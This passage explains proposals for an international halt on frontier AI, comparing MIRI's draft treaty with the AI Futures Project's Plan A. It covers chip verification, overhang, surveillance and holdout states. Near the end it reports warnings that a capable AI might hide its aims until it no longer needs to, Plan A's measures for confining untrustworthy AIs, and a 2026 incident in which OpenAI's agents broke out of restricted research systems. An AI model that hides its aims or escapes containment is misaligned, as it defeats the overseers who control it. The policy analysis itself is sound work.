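The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles set no conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their commentary: several years in which alignment researchers have reliably solved the problems they set out to solve, agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

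### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan for governments, called Plan A, and describes it year by year. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, sets out most of its steps. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, adds the halt with which it opens:

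1. In 2028 or 2029 an American president proposes a deal, China accepts, and both countries declare their computing power.
2. All new training stops worldwide while they negotiate the details. Chips may still run existing models.
3. In the early 2030s companies resume training in monitored data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s development stops at the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside data centres that they cannot leave.
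5. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as the launch of nuclear weapons. AIs then develop superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the principles behind these steps in a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said governments should gain time, make companies publish their AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the arrangement reversible. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check how it did so.

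Most people would not experience Plan A as a slowdown. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033, governments then limit growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a payment funded by the growth. Governments would have faster growth under Plan A than any country has ever had, whereas MIRI's treaty would require them to give up most of the gains from more capable AI.

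Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, but tries to portray every other country realistically. Its writers think China would agree because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A reader of the announcement doubted the assumption about Washington, because politicians would first have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that it is inseparable from relations with China. Even then, they might prefer to take over the AI companies, which would be simpler and more popular.

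The writers put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe is about 15 per cent. He also thinks it as likely as not that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. By that estimate, a president who waited until 2029 to propose the deal would probably be too late to prevent the automation it is meant to control. Kokotajlo now says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

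### How inspectors would check compliance

Both designs rely on inspectors being able to track chips from the factory to the computing jobs they run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, lists the amount, location and use of computing power among the things inspectors can verify now or will be able to soon.

Counting comes first. Inspectors at the few factories that make AI chips and their memory would record each new chip and follow it until someone installed it in a declared data centre. For older chips, governments would require owners to report what they have and compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records:

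Missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips certified as destroyed

If manufacturers have made a million chips, owners have declared 960,000 and inspectors have certified the destruction of 25,000, then 15,000 are missing. MIRI's treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have watched its destruction, so that nobody can hide a working chip by calling it scrap.

Investigators would then look for the missing chips. Large data centres are visible to satellites because of their size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For small clusters, police would have to rely on sales records, informants and undercover purchases.

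At a declared site, inspectors would compare the chips with the register, install cameras and seals, and approve every transfer. The IAEA already does similar work with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chip owners would object to foreign inspectors seeing customers' data or military work, so the treaty allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

The inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, needs much less communication between chips than training does. Slow cables between groups of chips would therefore allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. To check more precisely, inspectors could require the operator to keep a record of every job and then repeat a random sample on separate computers to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the jobs were falsely recorded and inspectors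 repeated n of them, they would catch at least one with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 95 per cent for 300 jobs. Operators therefore could not get away with many false entries even if inspectors repeated only a tiny part of the work.

This method fails if the operator can leave jobs out of the record or alter it afterwards. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a MIRI design in which devices on the network cables capture evidence of what passes between the chips. The operator has to commit to a record before learning which parts inspectors will test. The tests run on computers with no outside connection to protect the operator's secrets. The author expects that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of chips used for inference, would not be enough.

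Finally, governments would use their own spies and satellites, and members of MIRI's treaty would promise not to obstruct them. Anyone who reported a violation would receive legal protection and, if necessary, asylum with their family. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may be afraid of what they are building. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

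Most of the methods for counting chips and inspecting buildings already exist, but there is still no reliable way to check what chips are doing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that tamper-resistant controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress since then. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace some of the repeated jobs but are not yet practical enough. Until the equipment is ready, inspectors could still confirm that chips are switched off, and MIRI's treaty requires owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. An agreement could therefore begin before the technology was finished, but it would be much more expensive.

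The cost of monitoring itself would be modest. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

Verifying a halt has become harder since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because existing models could not contribute much to such research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that by October 2026 models could. A treaty signed now would have to include monitoring of how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and Scher and colleagues had warned that monitoring use would require more invasive controls.

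### Secret projects and overhang

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a government using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, by which time Plan A should have achieved its aims. But in the example above, the missing 1.5 per cent amounts to 15,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 hours. Scher and colleagues therefore stress that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

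The estimate of 98.5 per cent may also be optimistic. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. An agreement would give inspectors access to records that outsiders lack today, but it has to work even if a government is hiding chips.

Under MIRI's treaty, nobody may move ahead legally, so even a slow secret project could eventually have the most capable AI in the world. Such a project would be less dangerous in this respect under Plan A, because it would have to overtake open projects with far more chips, which according to the plan it could not do. But companies would publish their methods under Plan A, and a secret project could copy them. It would not have this help under MIRI's restrictions on research, though Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

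Overhang is a problem for both designs because neither destroys existing chips. Under the table's assumptions, a country that had 100,000 H100s and broke the agreement could complete a training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 54 days. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided that the benefits of using existing AI were worth having less warning of a violation. Their treaty would limit yearly chip production and research so that less overhang accumulates during the halt. They suggest that the United States and China could also install switches that would let each disable the other's clusters.

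Plan A would create a larger overhang, since companies would keep building data centres and improving their methods. Kokotajlo acknowledges that if the deal collapsed, countries might race with 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. He wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed in that case. Even if this worked, the published research would remain, and expert-level AIs would be much better at helping their owners race than the models of 2029.

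### Surveillance and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and watch data centres, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, openness, and joint control by several countries. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research.

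This reply compares the treaty with a race that ends in superintelligence. A reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away would compare the treaty with ordinary life and see a large increase in surveillance for little benefit. But the surveillance would be far narrower than what Bostrom described in 2019, since most people don't own chips that would have to be registered and don't do AI research.

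Only MIRI's treaty would track researchers. Plan A would make companies publish their research, so outsiders could see what values the companies were giving their AIs. Kokotajlo expects this openness, and the spread of similar AI to many companies and countries, to prevent any one group from dominating. But fast growth also brings dangers, including new weapons, so the plan confines AI-assisted industry to special zones that all participating countries monitor.

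Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would also concentrate power in AIs, giving them the final say over nuclear weapons and other dangers around 2040. Its supporters answer that this would happen only after researchers were very sure the AIs were aligned, and that people would still make everyday policy. But if the researchers were wrong, people might be unable to take the power back.

### States that refuse to join

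Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China halted, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their treaty offers other countries access to chips and AI services if they join and denies them chips and chipmaking equipment if they refuse. They think the two leading powers together could persuade or suppress almost anyone.

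The treaty becomes much more dangerous if incentives fail. Its members agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the country under attack has not agreed to this. If that country had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could start the kind of war it is meant to help prevent. Scher and colleagues hope that openly threatening force would make using it unnecessary.

Astral Codex Ten treats other countries as a smaller problem, arguing that none of them can do much with AI without American or Chinese help. Plan A would bring them in as observers with a share of the benefits. They may still depend on that help in 2029, but a deal that lasts until 2040 gives them time to build their own chips.

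Both designs fail if the United States or China refuses. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and they outline a gradual route that begins with joint declarations, secure hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would be an early step on that route.

### When the halt would end

Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire by becoming a permanent ban. MIRI's draft treaty is open to this objection. Its drafters intend it to end, but the text sets no condition for ending it. The council needs consensus to relax it, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They want the agreement to allow a long halt and let world leaders shorten it if alignment turns out to be easier.

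Supporters of Plan A worry more that a long halt would collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces lasted a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. If an agreement on AI is likely to fail within a few decades, governments should use the time to build AIs that can help with alignment. Plan A might still not end on schedule, because it allows the pause at expert level to continue until alignment is solved.

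Plan A allows developers to keep building more capable AI, so it faces an objection that MIRI's treaty does not. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which system will be dangerous. They also doubt that the first AIs able to do alignment research would be trustworthy or controllable. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to.

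Plan A assumes that the AIs may be untrustworthy and would confine them to data centres. The connections out would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, guards would search everyone who left, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Companies could take these precautions because they would be under less pressure to race. In 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's restricted research systems, and Plan A would have to contain far more capable AIs for several years.
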